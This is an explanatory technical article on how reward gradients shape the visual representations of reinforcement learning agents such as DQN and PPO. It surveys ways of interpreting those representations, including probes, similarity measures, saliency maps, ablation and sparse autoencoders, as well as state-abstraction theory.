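# How reward shapes the visual representations learned by reinforcement learning agents

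## How does reward reach the part of an agent that sees?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. Many agents work from images, such as the screen of a video game or the view from a robot's camera. A neural network turns each image into a list of numbers, which the agent uses to choose its actions. In the simplest setup, nobody labels the balls, walls or enemies in the image. The network's weights start out random and change mainly in response to the reward, a single number per step that is often zero. The features the network learns to detect therefore depend on how the reward reaches the weights.

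### States, rewards and values

In the Atari game Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. The *state* is everything about the game that affects what happens next, including the ball's position and direction and which bricks remain. The agent doesn't see the state directly, only an *observation*, which is the picture on the screen. A single picture doesn't show which way the ball is moving, so agents usually take the last few frames as input. At each step the agent takes an *action*, the game moves to a new state, and the agent receives a *reward*, which in Atari games is the change in score.

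A good move may pay off only much later. The *return* therefore adds up all the rewards from step t onwards:

G_t = r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + …

The *discount* γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. For example, with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 received 15 steps ahead is worth 0.86 now (Murphy, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning*). A *policy* π(a|x) gives the probability of each action a for an observation x. A *value function* v(x) is the return the agent can expect from x onwards if it follows a given policy. The action value Q(x, a) is the return it can expect if it takes action a first and then follows the policy.

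The usual network has two parts, an *encoder* and one or more *heads*. The encoder turns the image into a vector φ(x), called the *representation*. Its first layers are convolutional, meaning that small filters slide across the image and respond to local patterns, and its last layer combines those responses into the vector. A *feature* is a unit or direction in this vector that responds to some property of the image. The heads are small output layers that compute values or action probabilities from the representation. In the best-known Atari network, the input is four grey frames of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers. Three convolutional layers and one fully connected layer reduce these to 512 numbers, from which the head computes one value for each of the 4 to 18 actions the game allows.

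### From hand-designed features to raw pixels

Before 2013, most successful reinforcement learning from images relied on hand-designed features. The learning algorithm fitted weights to these features, so reward could change how much a feature counted but not what it responded to. In 2010, Sascha Lange and Martin Riedmiller had a network learn the features by compressing images into a short code, and then learned action values from that code. Murphy credits them with the first deep reinforcement learning agent to work from pixels. Reward still did not shape the features, because the network that produced them was trained for compression.

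*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) trained a single network *end to end*, from pixels to action values, on the game score. It argued that such a network may learn features directly relevant to telling good actions from bad. The agent, DQN, beat earlier learning methods on six of seven Atari games and a human expert on three. *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2015) extended the test to 49 games. DQN beat the best existing reinforcement learning methods on 43 of them and passed 75% of a professional tester's score on 29. The paper says its approach "uses reward to continuously shape representations within the convolutional network".

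Mnih and colleagues used the same method for every game but trained a new network each time, and the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained on one game could not play another well. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Echchahed and Castro, 2025) adds that end-to-end agents need more data and generalise worse as their environments grow more complex. Many researchers have responded by giving the encoder some training of its own.

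### DQN and PPO

DQN learns the action values Q(x, a) and takes the action with the highest value, except for a share of random moves to explore. It stores each step (image, action, reward, next image) in a replay memory of the last million frames and trains on small random batches from it. For each step in a batch, training moves Q(x, a) towards a target, which is the reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next image. This is *temporal-difference (TD) learning*, and the gap between target and estimate is the TD error. The target comes from the network's own estimates and would shift with every update, so the 2015 version computes it with an older copy of the network, refreshed at intervals. According to Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions*, performance deteriorated severely without the replay memory.

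PPO adjusts the policy directly. In *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) have the agent play for a stretch with its current policy, then estimate each action's *advantage*, which is how much better it turned out than the value function had predicted. Training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Because PPO trains on the same batch several times, the policy could move far from the one that collected the data, and clipping limits this. Once an action's probability has moved by a set fraction (20% in their best setting) in the direction its advantage favours, that action stops contributing to the policy's gradient. On seven simulated robot tasks, the clipped version averaged 0.82 on a scale where a random policy scores 0. Without clipping, the average was −0.39, because of a very bad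 result on one task.

PPO trains an *actor*, which chooses actions, and a *critic*, which estimates values. They can use a *shared encoder*, which turns the image into one vector for both, or *separate encoders*, which produce a vector for each. Murphy describes a single network with two output heads, one for the actor and one for the critic, as common practice. Training this network maximises one combined objective: the policy term, minus a constant times the value error, plus a bonus for keeping the policy varied. The constant sets how strongly the critic's error influences the shared encoder.

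*Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) cites two earlier studies in which separate encoders for the actor and critic led to faster learning and better generalisation. One proposed explanation is that the gradients of the actor and critic interfere with each other when the two share an encoder. *Contrastive Behavioral Similarity Embeddings for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses an intermediate design in which the actor and critic share their convolutional layers but only the critic's gradient updates them, so the actor has to use the filters that the critic's training produces.

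In *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL* (2026), the DQN and PPO networks for a navigation task had identical convolutional and fully connected layers and differed only in their heads. Any difference between their trained encoders must therefore come from the training signal passed back through those heads or from the images each agent sees as it plays.

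### From the error to the encoder

The simplest case is a head that computes the value as a weighted sum of the features:

v(x) = w · φ(x)

Suppose the agent moves from image x to image x′ and receives reward r. The TD error is

δ = r + γ v(x′) − v(x)

Training reduces ½δ² while treating the target, r + γ v(x′), as a constant. The derivative of ½δ² with respect to v(x) is then −δ, and the derivative of v(x) with respect to φ(x) is w. By the chain rule, the change in the representation that reduces the error fastest is proportional to

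δ w

The representation is the output of the encoder, so one more application of the chain rule gives the update to the encoder's own weights θ, with learning rate α:

Δθ = α δ (∂φ(x)/∂θ)ᵀ w

The error δ is positive if things went better than predicted and negative if they went worse. The head's weights w determine how much each feature contributes to the prediction. The derivative ∂φ/∂θ measures how much each feature would change on this image if the filters changed. If the outcome was better than predicted and a feature has a positive weight in the head, the filters shift so that the feature responds more strongly to images like x. The head's weights change at the same time, in proportion to δ φ(x). *On The Effect of Auxiliary Tasks on Representation Dynamics* (Lyle and Rowland, 2021) derives this pair of updates for an idealised agent. Hand-designed features correspond to setting α to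 zero, so that only the head learns.

Reward appears in δ only on the step where it arrives, but the term γ v(x′) lets frames from long before a reward train the encoder too. Murphy works through a small corridor with a reward of 1 at the end, a discount of 0.9 and a learning rate of 1. After the first episode, only the last position before the reward has a nonzero value, which is 1. In the second episode, the position before that gets a value of 0.9, and in the third, the one before that gets 0.81. Each of these changes is a TD error, and in a network each would also pass into the encoder.

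In DQN, the head weights for the action the agent took play the role of w, so no error passes back through the other actions' weights on that step. Mnih and colleagues also set every positive reward to 1 and every negative reward to −1 during training, to keep the errors on the same scale across games. Gains of ten points and a thousand points therefore reach the encoder as the same reward.

For a policy head, let each action have its own weights w_a, and let the probabilities come from the scores w_a · φ(x) through the softmax function, which turns any set of scores into probabilities that sum to 1. Training pushes up the logarithm of π(a|x) in proportion to the advantage Â. The corresponding push on the representation is

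Â (w_a − Σ_b π(b|x) w_b)

The advantage replaces the TD error. The term in brackets is the chosen action's weights minus the average weights over all actions, so anything that raises every action's score equally cancels out.

The two signals are closely related. In PPO, the advantage is a sum of TD errors, with later ones counting for less. In the version Murphy describes, the critic's target is its old estimate plus the advantage. Ignoring the entropy bonus, the same number therefore drives both heads, up to a constant, on the first update after each stretch of play. The two heads affect the encoder differently because that number passes through different weights in each.

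### Coin and background

A small example that can be worked by hand shows the mechanism. Images have two pixels, "coin" and "background". The encoder has one feature, u · x, where x is the image and u holds one weight per pixel. The head weight stays at 1, so the value estimate equals the feature. Episodes last one step, so there is no next value and δ is the reward minus the estimate. The reward is 1 for a frame with the coin, x = (1, 1), and 0 for a frame without it, x = (0, 1). The two frames alternate, and with a learning rate of 0.1 each update is u ← u + 0.1 δ x.

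| Update | Frame | Reward | Estimate | δ | u afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 | (0.1, 0.1) |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 0 | 0.1 | −0.1 | (0.1, 0.09) |
| 3 | (1, 1) | 1 | 0.19 | 0.81 | (0.181, 0.171) |
| 4 | (0, 1) | 0 | 0.171 | −0.171 | (0.181, 0.154) |

The first reward strengthens both pixels' weights equally, because both pixels were lit when it came. The weights begin to differ only on the frame without the coin. There the background alone produces an estimate above zero but no reward arrives, so the negative error slightly reduces the background's weight and leaves the coin's unchanged. For a while the background still gains more from coin frames than it loses on the others. Measured after each pair of frames, its weight climbs to 0.27 at the eighth pair and then declines. After a hundred pairs u is about (0.99, 0.01). Without any label marking the coin, it converges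 to (1, 0), the only setting that predicts both rewards exactly.

### What the gradient leaves out

The error signal reaches the encoder only along directions that the heads use. A representation may have 512 dimensions, but a single value head trains it along only one direction for any given image, and a DQN head with 18 actions trains it along at most 18. These directions shift as the heads learn, so the encoder can change in many ways over a training run. But a property of the image that doesn't help any head predict or choose better gets no training signal of its own. In the coin example, if the head weight had been 0, u would have stayed at (0, 0) whatever the rewards were. Lyle and Rowland point out that a real agent can come close to this when rewards are rare, because a head with near-zero weights already predicts almost every return correctly.

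The rule is exact in the idealised agent, where each state's vector can move freely. In a convolutional network, all images share the same filters, so an update for one image also moves the vectors of others, possibly in directions that don't correspond to any head's training signal.

The encoder is also limited by its data, because it trains only on images that the agent's own behaviour produces. Mnih and colleagues described the resulting feedback loop in 2013. If the agent estimates that moving left is best, most of its training images come from the left-hand side, and if it then comes to favour moving right, the images shift too. Replay reduces these swings by mixing in older play, while PPO trains on fresh play each time. Offline reinforcement learning avoids the loop by training on a fixed set of recorded play. In the coin example, an agent that only ever saw frames with the coin would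 settle at (0.5, 0.5), with half the credit on the background.

This loop also connects encoders that share no weights. The advantage depends on the critic's estimates, so the critic affects which actions become more likely and therefore which images the actor's encoder trains on next, even though no gradient passes between the two encoders. Garcin and colleagues found that a critic with its own encoder tends to bias the policy's updates in ways that make the critic's own learning problem easier.

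## How can one find out what an encoder represents?

The numbers in a representation have no labels, so a unit might respond to the ball, the score display or a mixture of the two. To find out, researchers train small readouts on the representation, measure how far apart it places different images, draw maps and heatmaps, and change the activations to see how the agent then behaves. Most of these methods show what information the representation contains, but only changing the activations directly tests whether the agent uses it.

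### Probes

A *probe* is a small classifier or regression model that predicts a known property of an image from its representation. To test whether an encoder represents the ball's position in Breakout, a researcher freezes the encoder so that training the probe doesn't change it, collects frames with known ball positions, and trains a linear layer to predict the position from φ(x). If the probe predicts well on new frames, the position can be read from the representation. Researchers usually keep the probe linear because a more powerful one could compute the position from features that barely represent it.

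Getting the labels is the hard part. Anand, Racah and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari*, took them from the console's memory. An Atari 2600 keeps the whole state of a game in 128 bytes, and annotated source code shows which byte holds the player's position, an enemy's position or the score. The resulting benchmark covers 22 games and about 300 variables. For each variable, a linear classifier is trained on 35,000 frames to predict which of 256 values the byte holds, then tested on 10,000 other frames. The benchmark reports the F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect classifier and falls with both false alarms and misses.

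Anand and colleagues built the benchmark mainly to compare encoders trained without reward, but they also probed PPO agents trained on 50 million frames. The scores below are averages over the 22 games, measured on frames from a PPO agent's play.

| What the probe works from | Mean F1 |
|---|---|
| Nothing (it always guesses the most common value) | 0.11 |
| Encoder of a PPO agent | 0.27 |
| Untrained encoder with random weights | 0.38 |
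| Best encoder trained without reward or labels | 0.62 |
| Encoder trained on the labels themselves | 0.78 |

The PPO agents' score of 0.27 is better than blind guessing, but it does not show that they had learned about the state of the game. On average, these variables were easier to read from the untrained encoder, whose random filters already preserve much of the picture. A probe on the raw pixels is another useful baseline, because it measures how readable the information was before encoding. An encoder can't add information to an image, only make what is there easier or harder to read. Anand and colleagues did not include a pixel probe.

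Low probe scores can also mislead. In Pong, the PPO agent averaged the maximum of 21 points, yet its features scored only 0.09, about the same as the untrained encoder's 0.10. An agent that plays this well is almost certainly responding to the ball or the paddles in some form. But a guess one pixel off counts as just as wrong as one on the far side of the screen, and the probe misses anything that the features express nonlinearly. Results also varied between games. In Montezuma's Revenge, where the agent never earned a point, its features did no better than guessing (0.07, against 0.68 for the untrained encoder), but in Tennis they did much better than the untrained encoder (0.66 against 0.25). Anand and colleagues call these results preliminary.

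Even a high probe score shows only that information can be read from the encoder, not that the agent uses it. Suppose an encoder has two features, one equal to the coin pixel and one equal to the background pixel, and the value head gives them weights of 1 and 0. A probe can read the background perfectly, but the background has no effect on the value. A probe can also read positions from the untrained encoder, although no policy has ever used them.

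Some probes test for information more directly related to the task. Echchahed and Castro describe a 2024 study whose probes predicted the reward in a state and the action an expert would take there. Scores on these tests correlated strongly with how well agents performed when they learned from the same representations.

### Distances between images

A probe tests only for properties that someone has labelled. Another approach is to compare whole representations, but a unit in one network has no particular counterpart in another, and the networks may have different numbers of units. *Representational similarity analysis* (RSA) avoids this problem by comparing distances. It describes a brain region or a model by the matrix of distances between its responses to a set of stimuli (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014, *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*). These distances show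 which differences between stimuli the representation emphasises.

For an encoder φ and images x₁ to x_n, one common choice of distance is

D_ij = ‖φ(x_i) − φ(x_j)‖

The similarity of encoders A and B is then the correlation between their distances over all pairs of images:

RSA(A, B) = corr(D^A_ij, D^B_ij), for all i < j

In an example with three images, image 1 shows a coin on a dark background, image 2 shows a coin on a bright background, and image 3 shows a dark background with no coin.

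| | Encoder A | Encoder B | Encoder C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| Image 2 | (5, 0) | (12, 0) | (0, 10, 0) |
| Image 3 | (0, 12) | (0, 5) | (0, 0, 24) |
| Distance 1–2 | 5 | 12 | 10 |
| Distance 1–3 (coin differs) | 12 | 5 | 24 |
| Distance 2–3 (both differ) | 13 | 13 | 26 |

Encoders A and C have different numbers of units and share no vectors except zeros, but C's distances are twice A's, so their similarity is 1. Encoder A separates images mainly by the coin, and encoder B mainly by the background. Each encoder's distances average 10. Subtracting that average leaves (−5, 2, 3) for A and (2, −5, 3) for B, and the correlation between them is −11/38, or −0.29. Many studies correlate the ranks of the distances instead, which here gives +0.5. Three images are far too few for a dependable answer, and real analyses use many more.

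The result also depends on which images the researcher picks. If some are much brighter than others, almost any two encoders, trained or not, will place the bright ones far from the dark ones. An untrained encoder is therefore as useful a control here as it is for probes.

Several related measures compare the vectors more directly:

- *Centred kernel alignment* (CKA), which *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) introduced, replaces distances with inner products between images and runs from 0 to 1.
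- SVCCA keeps the strongest directions of each representation, finds the combinations of them that correlate best across the two networks, and averages those correlations.
- PWCCA does much the same but gives more weight to the combinations that account for more of the original representation.

If X and Y hold the two representations, with one row per image and each column's mean subtracted, the simplest form of CKA is

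CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) describes this as the cosine of the angle between the two tables of inner products.

The measures differ in which transformations they ignore. *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) notes that CKA ignores rotations and uniform changes of scale, while SVCCA ignores any invertible linear transformation. Encoder B is encoder A with one axis stretched and the other shrunk, so matching the two by their best correlations gives a perfect score, while CKA gives 0.54. The perfect score correctly reflects that a linear head could read the same information from both encoders, but it does not show that one mostly expresses the coin and the other mostly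 the background.

Such measures can be tested on two copies of a network trained from different random weights. Each layer in one copy should be most similar to the same layer in the other. According to *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021), CKA passed this test but SVCCA and PWCCA failed it. The choice of measure doesn't always matter, though. In the 2019 comparison of recurrent networks, both CKA and SVCCA grouped the networks by architecture.

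### Counting directions

A representation with 512 units may use far fewer than 512 independent directions. The eigenvalues λ of its covariance matrix measure how much the vectors vary along each one. The *participation ratio* turns them into a count:

(Σλ)² / Σλ²

With four eigenvalues of 1, the participation ratio is 16/4 = 4. With eigenvalues of 9, 1, 1 and 1, it is 144/84, or about 1.7, because one direction dominates.

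*Effective rank* has several definitions, usually based on singular values, which are proportional to the square roots of these eigenvalues. In the second example, the singular values are in the ratio 3 : 1 : 1 : 1. One definition counts how many singular values, starting with the largest, are needed to reach 99% of their sum, and here all 4 are needed. Another scales the singular values to sum to 1 and takes the exponential of their entropy, which gives about 3.5. The same representation has 1.7, 3.5 or 4 dimensions depending on the formula, so results are comparable only if they use the same definition.

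These counts can be computed without labels, and a falling rank during training can be a sign of representation collapse, in which the encoder barely distinguishes one image from another. But they don't show what the directions represent. For example, an encoder that spreads background noise over twenty directions has a higher rank than one that represents the ball's position in two.

Echchahed and Castro also describe a check on local structure that does use the true states. It finds each image's nearest neighbours in the representation and measures how far their true game states are from that image's own. Without true states, a researcher can look at the neighbouring images and judge whether they belong together.

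### Mutual information

*Mutual information* measures how much knowing the representation reduces uncertainty about some quantity Y:

I(φ; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | φ)

Here H(Y) is the uncertainty about Y, in bits, before the representation is known, and H(Y | φ) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Suppose an agent trains on eight equally common levels of a game, each with its own layout, and Y is the level. Then H(Y) is 3 bits. If the representation narrows the level down to two equally likely possibilities, 1 bit of uncertainty remains, so the mutual information is 2 bits. Researchers compare this figure with the representation's information about value. A representation that contains a lot of information about the level but little about value may have memorised layouts instead of learning what matters in all of them.

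Unlike a linear probe, mutual information measures every kind of dependence, however complex. This is also a weakness, because an encoder that gives every distinct image a slightly different vector keeps, in principle, all the information in the image, even if its weights are random.

Mutual information is also hard to estimate. The definition requires the probability of each vector, but in hundreds of dimensions almost every vector in a sample occurs only once. Most estimators therefore train a second network to produce a lower bound. One popular bound, InfoNCE, measures how well that network picks out the true partner of an image from N candidates, and it can't exceed log₂ N bits. Anand and colleagues trained their encoders with 64 images per batch, which limits the bound to 6 bits, less than the 8 bits in a byte of game memory. A probe also gives a lower bound, because H(Y) minus the probe's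 average log loss can't exceed the true mutual information.

A large total can come from an unimportant variable. Anand and colleagues tested an encoder trained to maximise a bound on the information shared between earlier and later frames. In the game Boxing, the on-screen clock is enough to match frames almost perfectly. Probes on that encoder scored 0.79 for the clock, but only 0.19 and 0.04 for the player's horizontal and vertical position.

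### Maps and heatmaps

Plots of an encoder's vectors can suggest properties that nobody thought to test. The *t-SNE* algorithm draws each vector as a point on a flat map, arranged so that close neighbours tend to stay close. In *Graying the black box*, Zahavy, Baram and Mannor (2016) recorded the activations of the last hidden layer of DQN agents over 120,000 states of each game and mapped them with t-SNE. They coloured the points by estimated value or by properties such as the ball's position, and looked at the frames in each cluster.

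In Breakout, one group of clusters held states in which the agent was digging a tunnel through the left side of the wall, and another held states after the tunnel was finished. A bug in the game sometimes lets the ball through an unfinished tunnel, and these frames formed their own cluster, with values as high as those of states with a finished tunnel. Zahavy and colleagues took this as a sign that the representation reflected how the game unfolds as well as how it looks. In Seaquest, a submarine game, the clusters divided mainly by oxygen level and by whether the agent had picked up a diver.

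Such maps also need a control. In *Analyzing the Hidden Activations of Deep Policy Networks*, McInroe, Spurrier and colleagues (2021) drew similar maps for agents controlling a robot gripper, using principal component analysis, which projects vectors onto the directions where they vary most. In trained networks, states with similar rewards lay close together. But a policy with random weights showed a similar pattern when its input was a compressed code from a separately trained network, though not when it took raw images. The pattern in the random policy came from the code, and reward played no part in it.

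*Saliency maps* highlight the parts of an image that most affect the network's output. Older versions use the gradient of the output with respect to each pixel. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, blur a small patch around each point instead and measure how much the action scores change:

S(i, j) = ½ ‖z(I) − z(I′)‖²

Here I is the original frame, I′ is the frame blurred around point (i, j), and z gives the action scores before they become probabilities. The agents were actor-critic agents, and a second map uses the critic's value in place of z. The strong Pong agent beat the built-in opponent more than 95% of the time. As the ball approached, blurring the ball had little effect on this agent's action scores, but blurring the agent's own paddle changed them a lot. Greydanus and colleagues concluded that the agent was exploiting a predictable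 opponent with a memorised sequence of moves. In Breakout, they linked a sudden rise in the critic's saliency on the far left of the wall to the start of tunnelling.

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, examined how researchers use such maps and found 46 claims about agents in 11 papers. Of these, 40 explained the agent's behaviour on the basis of the map, but only 3 came with further or more direct evidence. Some claims were impossible to test, such as the claim that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy. That example matches a caption by Zahavy and colleagues.

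Atrey and colleagues then tested three explanations of their own, using versions of Breakout and Amidar in which they could change the state of the game and not just the pixels:

- **Tunnels in Breakout.** The gap in the bricks was highly salient, which suggested that the agent aimed at tunnels. When they moved the bricks, or mirrored the whole scene, the saliency did not follow the gap.
- **The score in Amidar.** The displayed score was often as salient as the player. Altering it in four different ways changed how much reward the agent earned, usually because it died earlier, but the saliency pattern stayed almost the same.
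- **Enemies in Amidar.** Nearby enemies seemed more salient to a human viewer. Measurements over 1,000 frames showed no consistent relationship with distance, and moving the enemies closer or further away had almost no effect on their saliency.

In Amidar, the saliency map correctly identified the score as something that affected the agent, but it didn't show how. Atrey and colleagues recommend using saliency maps to form hypotheses, then testing those hypotheses with experiments.

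In *Why the Agent Made that Decision*, Zuo, Khan and colleagues tested saliency maps differently. They kept the parts of each image that a map marked as salient, replaced the rest with background, and checked whether the agent still chose the same action. With the blur-based maps of Greydanus and colleagues, the agent chose the same action in 93% of cases in a simple driving simulator but in only 17% in Super Mario Bros. Zuo and colleagues partly attribute this to the method blurring one patch at a time, which misses the joint effect of several patches. Their own maps scored between 88% and nearly 100% across six environments, though they had trained the network that produces the maps to pass this kind of test.

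### Changing the activations

The strongest evidence comes from changing a feature inside the network and watching the agent. A researcher can *ablate* the feature by setting it to zero or to its average, *clamp* it at a high value, or *swap* in the value it takes on another image. The image and the rest of the representation stay the same, so any immediate change in the output must come from that feature. With a linear value head, swapping feature k from image x′ into image x changes the value by

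w_k (φ_k(x′) − φ_k(x))

If φ_k is the coin feature, copying it from a frame with a coin into a frame without one should raise the value as though a coin had appeared. Copying a feature whose head weight is zero would leave the value unchanged, even if a probe could read that feature well. Researchers can also edit the weights, as in an experiment that made a CoinRun agent blind to particular obstacles.

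Norton (2026), in *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used ablation on PPO agents whose convolutional filters stayed at their random starting values. In the standard version of Pong, as few as one to three of the 64 units in the first trained layer were active, compared with 55 to 64 when the filters could also learn. Removing the active units reduced play to a random level in four games. This shows that the agents needed those units, but it reveals little about what each one does. If the other units are inactive, removing all the active ones leaves the policy with no information about the game. Removing them one at a time, or swapping their values between frames, would be more informative.

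Interventions can mislead in other ways. Setting a unit to zero may create a combination of activations that never occurs in play, and the agent may fail for that reason alone. A change of the same size in a random direction is a useful control. If two features encode the ball's position, ablating either one may not change the agent's behaviour, even though the agent uses both. Once the intervention changes an action, the agent sees different images, so later differences in behaviour are harder to trace to the feature.

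### Sparse autoencoders

All these interventions depend on choosing a feature to change, and a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that tries to separate them. It rewrites an activation vector h as a longer list of numbers f, almost all of them zero, and then rebuilds h from that list:

f = ReLU(W h + b),  ĥ = c + Σ f_i u_i

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and each u_i is a learned direction of length 1. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the size of the numbers:

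‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ f_i

The penalty pushes the autoencoder to reconstruct each activation from a few directions. Ideally, each direction then represents one thing, such as "gripper near the bowl".

*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to robot policies including OpenVLA and π0.5, which produce movements from camera images and a written instruction. The study shows how the method works on a policy with visual input. However, these two policies learned by imitating recorded demonstrations, not from reward, so the study is not evidence about how reward affects an encoder.

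Ahmed and colleagues used a fixed rule to name features from a list of concepts drawn up in advance. They kept a name only if, in episodes not used to choose it, the concept was true at least 90% of the time the feature was active. Many names passed this test in OpenVLA. The same rule produced no names for individual neurons, random directions or an autoencoder fitted to an untrained copy of the policy.

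They then clamped the named features while the simulated robot moved. In OpenVLA, this raised the share of steps in the named direction from at most 25% to at least 92% for 12 of 14 kinds of motion, while clamping other features or random directions had little effect. In π0.5, clamping a feature named for movement in one direction reduced such movement from 36% of steps to 6%. The feature predicted that movement and the policy depended on it, but its effect was the opposite of what its name suggested, which no probe or name based on correlation could have revealed.

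The results also depend on how researchers fit the autoencoder. An earlier study of OpenVLA by Swann and colleagues classed fewer than one feature in 200 as general. Most responded only to particular episodes or scenes. Ahmed and colleagues think their results differ partly because the earlier study averaged all the activations in a frame before fitting the autoencoder, while their own treated each image patch and word separately.

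An autoencoder trained only to reconstruct activations may devote some features to information that the policy ignores. To address this, *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which studies an agent that sorts shapes into buckets, also trains the sparse code to predict the agent's action scores.

### Methods compared

| Method | Question it answers | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
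| Probe | Can a simple readout recover this property? | Assuming the agent uses whatever is readable, or leaving out the untrained and raw-pixel baselines |
| RSA, CKA | Do two encoders treat the same images as alike? | Crediting training with a similarity that comes from the images |
| SVCCA, PWCCA | Do two encoders contain matching linear combinations of features? | Overlooking how strongly each encoder expresses them |
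| Effective rank, participation ratio | How many independent directions does the representation use? | Comparing different definitions, or taking a high count as a sign of useful features |
| Mutual information | How much does the representation reveal about a quantity, in any form? | Treating a loose bound as the true value |
| t-SNE map | Which images lie close together? | Reading clusters as learned concepts without a control |
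| Saliency map | Which parts of the image affect the output? | Inferring a strategy from a highlighted region |
| Ablating, clamping, swapping | Does behaviour depend on this feature? | Creating activations that never occur in play |
| Sparse autoencoder | Which separate features make up the activations? | Trusting a feature's name without testing it on new data and by clamping |

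## What can an encoder ignore without losing reward?

Probes and distance measures can show that an encoder has dropped an image's background, but not whether dropping it was safe. That depends on what counts as relevant to the task, which the theory of *state abstraction* defines in several ways. An abstraction groups states, and an agent that sees only the group treats every state in it alike. An encoder groups images in this way when it gives them the same vector.

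### From fine to coarse groupings

In 2006 Lihong Li, Thomas Walsh and Michael Littman ordered the definitions of state abstraction then in use from fine to coarse. *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, by the same three researchers, summarises the five levels and their guarantees. An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard model of a task, made up of states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. Planning here means computing a policy from a known model of the merged states. Q-learning is the learning rule that DQN applies with a neural network.

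| States share a group if they have the same… | Planning on the groups | Q-learning on the groups |
|---|---|---|
| rewards and transitions, for every action | Optimal | Optimal |
| action values, under every policy | Optimal | Optimal |
| optimal action values | Optimal | Optimal |
| best action, with the same value | Optimal | May never settle, but its preferred actions are optimal |
| best action | Can be suboptimal | Can settle on a suboptimal policy |

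Coarser abstractions merge more states and preserve less information. Suppose state s gives a reward of 0.9 and ends the episode, while state t gives no reward and leads to state u, which gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. With a discount of 0.9, s and t both have a value of 0.9, so an abstraction based on optimal action values can merge them. The agent loses no reward, but it can no longer predict when the reward will come. If the discount changed to 0.99, t would have a higher value than s, but the merged representation couldn't distinguish them.

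Merging states only because they share a best action can reduce the reward an agent earns, even when the task stays the same. Suppose an agent can go left to room A for a reward of −1, or right to room B for a reward of 0. The best action in both rooms is "grab", which gives a reward of 10 in A and 1 in B. Ignoring discounting, left is worth 9 and right is worth 1. If the agent merges the rooms, they share a single value v, so left appears to be worth v − 1 and right v. Q-learning will therefore choose right whatever v is. The best policy, which is to go left and then grab, is still available after merging, and Walsh and colleagues note that methods that search over policies directly may still work.

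One example is a grid world whose state also includes a colour and a counter. One action raises the counter for a fixed penalty, and another raises the colour for a penalty that depends on the current colour. The abstraction has to keep the agent's position and the colour to preserve the optimal action values. Position is enough to preserve the best action and its value. The horizontal coordinate is enough to preserve only the best action, but planning with that coordinate alone produces a suboptimal policy.

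These guarantees assume exact groups and a separate stored value for each. A neural network approximates both, so the guarantees may not hold for it, but the ladder is still a standard for comparison.

### Bisimulation and relabelled actions

The finest rung is *bisimulation*. A grouping of states is a bisimulation if, for any two states s and t in the same group, every action a and every group C,

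R(s, a) = R(t, a)

P(C | s, a) = P(C | t, a)

Here R is the reward and P(C | s, a) is the probability that the next state falls in group C. Putting every state in its own group satisfies both conditions, so the useful bisimulation is the coarsest one. If the background of an image changes independently of the agent's actions and never affects the reward, the coarsest bisimulation ignores it. But it keeps anything that matters for any action, including bad ones. In the grid world above, it would keep the colour, although the colour never changes the best action.

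Bisimulation compares actions by name, so it misses symmetries such as reflection. An *MDP homomorphism* allows actions to change names from state to state. It consists of a map f from states to the states of a smaller task, and for each state s a map g_s from actions to that task's actions, such that

R(s, a) = R̄(f(s), g_s(a))

P(f(s′) = c | s, a) = P̄(c | f(s), g_s(a))

where s′ is the next state, c is any state of the smaller task, and R̄ and P̄ are that task's rewards and transitions. If every g_s leaves the actions as they are, f is an ordinary bisimulation.

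*Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL* illustrates the difference with a two-by-two grid. The agent starts at the bottom left, the goal is at the top right, and a move into a wall leaves the agent where it is. The other two squares then have the following properties.

| Action | From the bottom right | From the top left |
|---|---|---|
| Up | Goal, reward 1 | Stays |
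| Right | Stays | Goal, reward 1 |
| Down | Stays | Start |
| Left | Start | Stays |

Bisimulation can't merge these squares, because "up" earns a reward in only one of them, and it merges no other pair. Reflecting the grid across the diagonal from start to goal swaps the two squares, and swapping "up" with "right" and "down" with "left" makes their columns match. The homomorphism therefore reduces four states to three and 16 action values to 8.

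However, an encoder can't fully merge the two squares if an ordinary policy head follows it. The best action is "up" in one square and "right" in the other, but the head would have to assign the same action probabilities to both if their vectors were identical. The vectors can therefore be similar but not identical. If the head predicts only the value of the state, they can be identical. DQN and PPO differ in which of these groupings their representations resemble.

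An encoder can ignore some symmetries without relabelling the actions. In *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation*, Freed, Singh and colleagues (2026) trained an agent called VIBES to move a two-jointed arm to a target. An image's nearest neighbours in the agent's representation included scenes in which the arm and target had rotated together about the centre. Because the actions turn the joints, the same sequence works in both scenes, and plain bisimulation can merge them.

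### Why reward does not remove surplus information

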